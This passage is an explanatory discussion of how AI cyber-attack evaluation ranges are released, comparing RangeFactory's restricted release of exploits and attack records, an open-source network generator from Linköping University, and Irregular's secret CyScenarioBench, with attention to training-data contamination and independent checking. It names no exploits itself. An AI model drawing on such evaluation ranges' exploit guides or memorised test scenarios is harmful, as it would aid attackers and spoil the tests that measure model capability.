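RangeFactory's developers propose a controlled release that separates the network descriptions and scoring information from the exploits, written guides and full attack records. Researchers could obtain the second group only for research and after a security review, and the developers could remove parts or refuse the request. This restriction is sensible because, although the flaws and many of the vulnerable machines were already public, a tested guide for turning each flaw into a foothold would save an attacker real work.

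Skandylas and Asplund of Linköping University released their generator, both of its platforms and 100,000 sample networks as open source. The release includes only 18 flaws across three types of subsystem, so it gives an attacker little help, and other groups can check how it works. A larger public collection would be less risky if it included only old flaws, which administrators have had years to repair. But models are also most likely to know old flaws from their training data, so such a collection would be among the most contaminated.

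Irregular keeps CyScenarioBench secret to avoid that. Secrecy protects the test for longer, but outsiders then have to trust the company that the scenarios work and have no unintended solutions, and that ten of them are varied enough. Irregular also worked with OpenAI on the evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, so readers have good reason to want an independent check.

A generator, unlike a handmade range, lets its developers publish the program, the checks and a set of example networks while withholding the recent flaws and the guides. Another evaluator could then load its own private flaws, generate its own networks and test the same models. If the two sets of scores agreed, outsiders would have reason to trust both without seeing either test.
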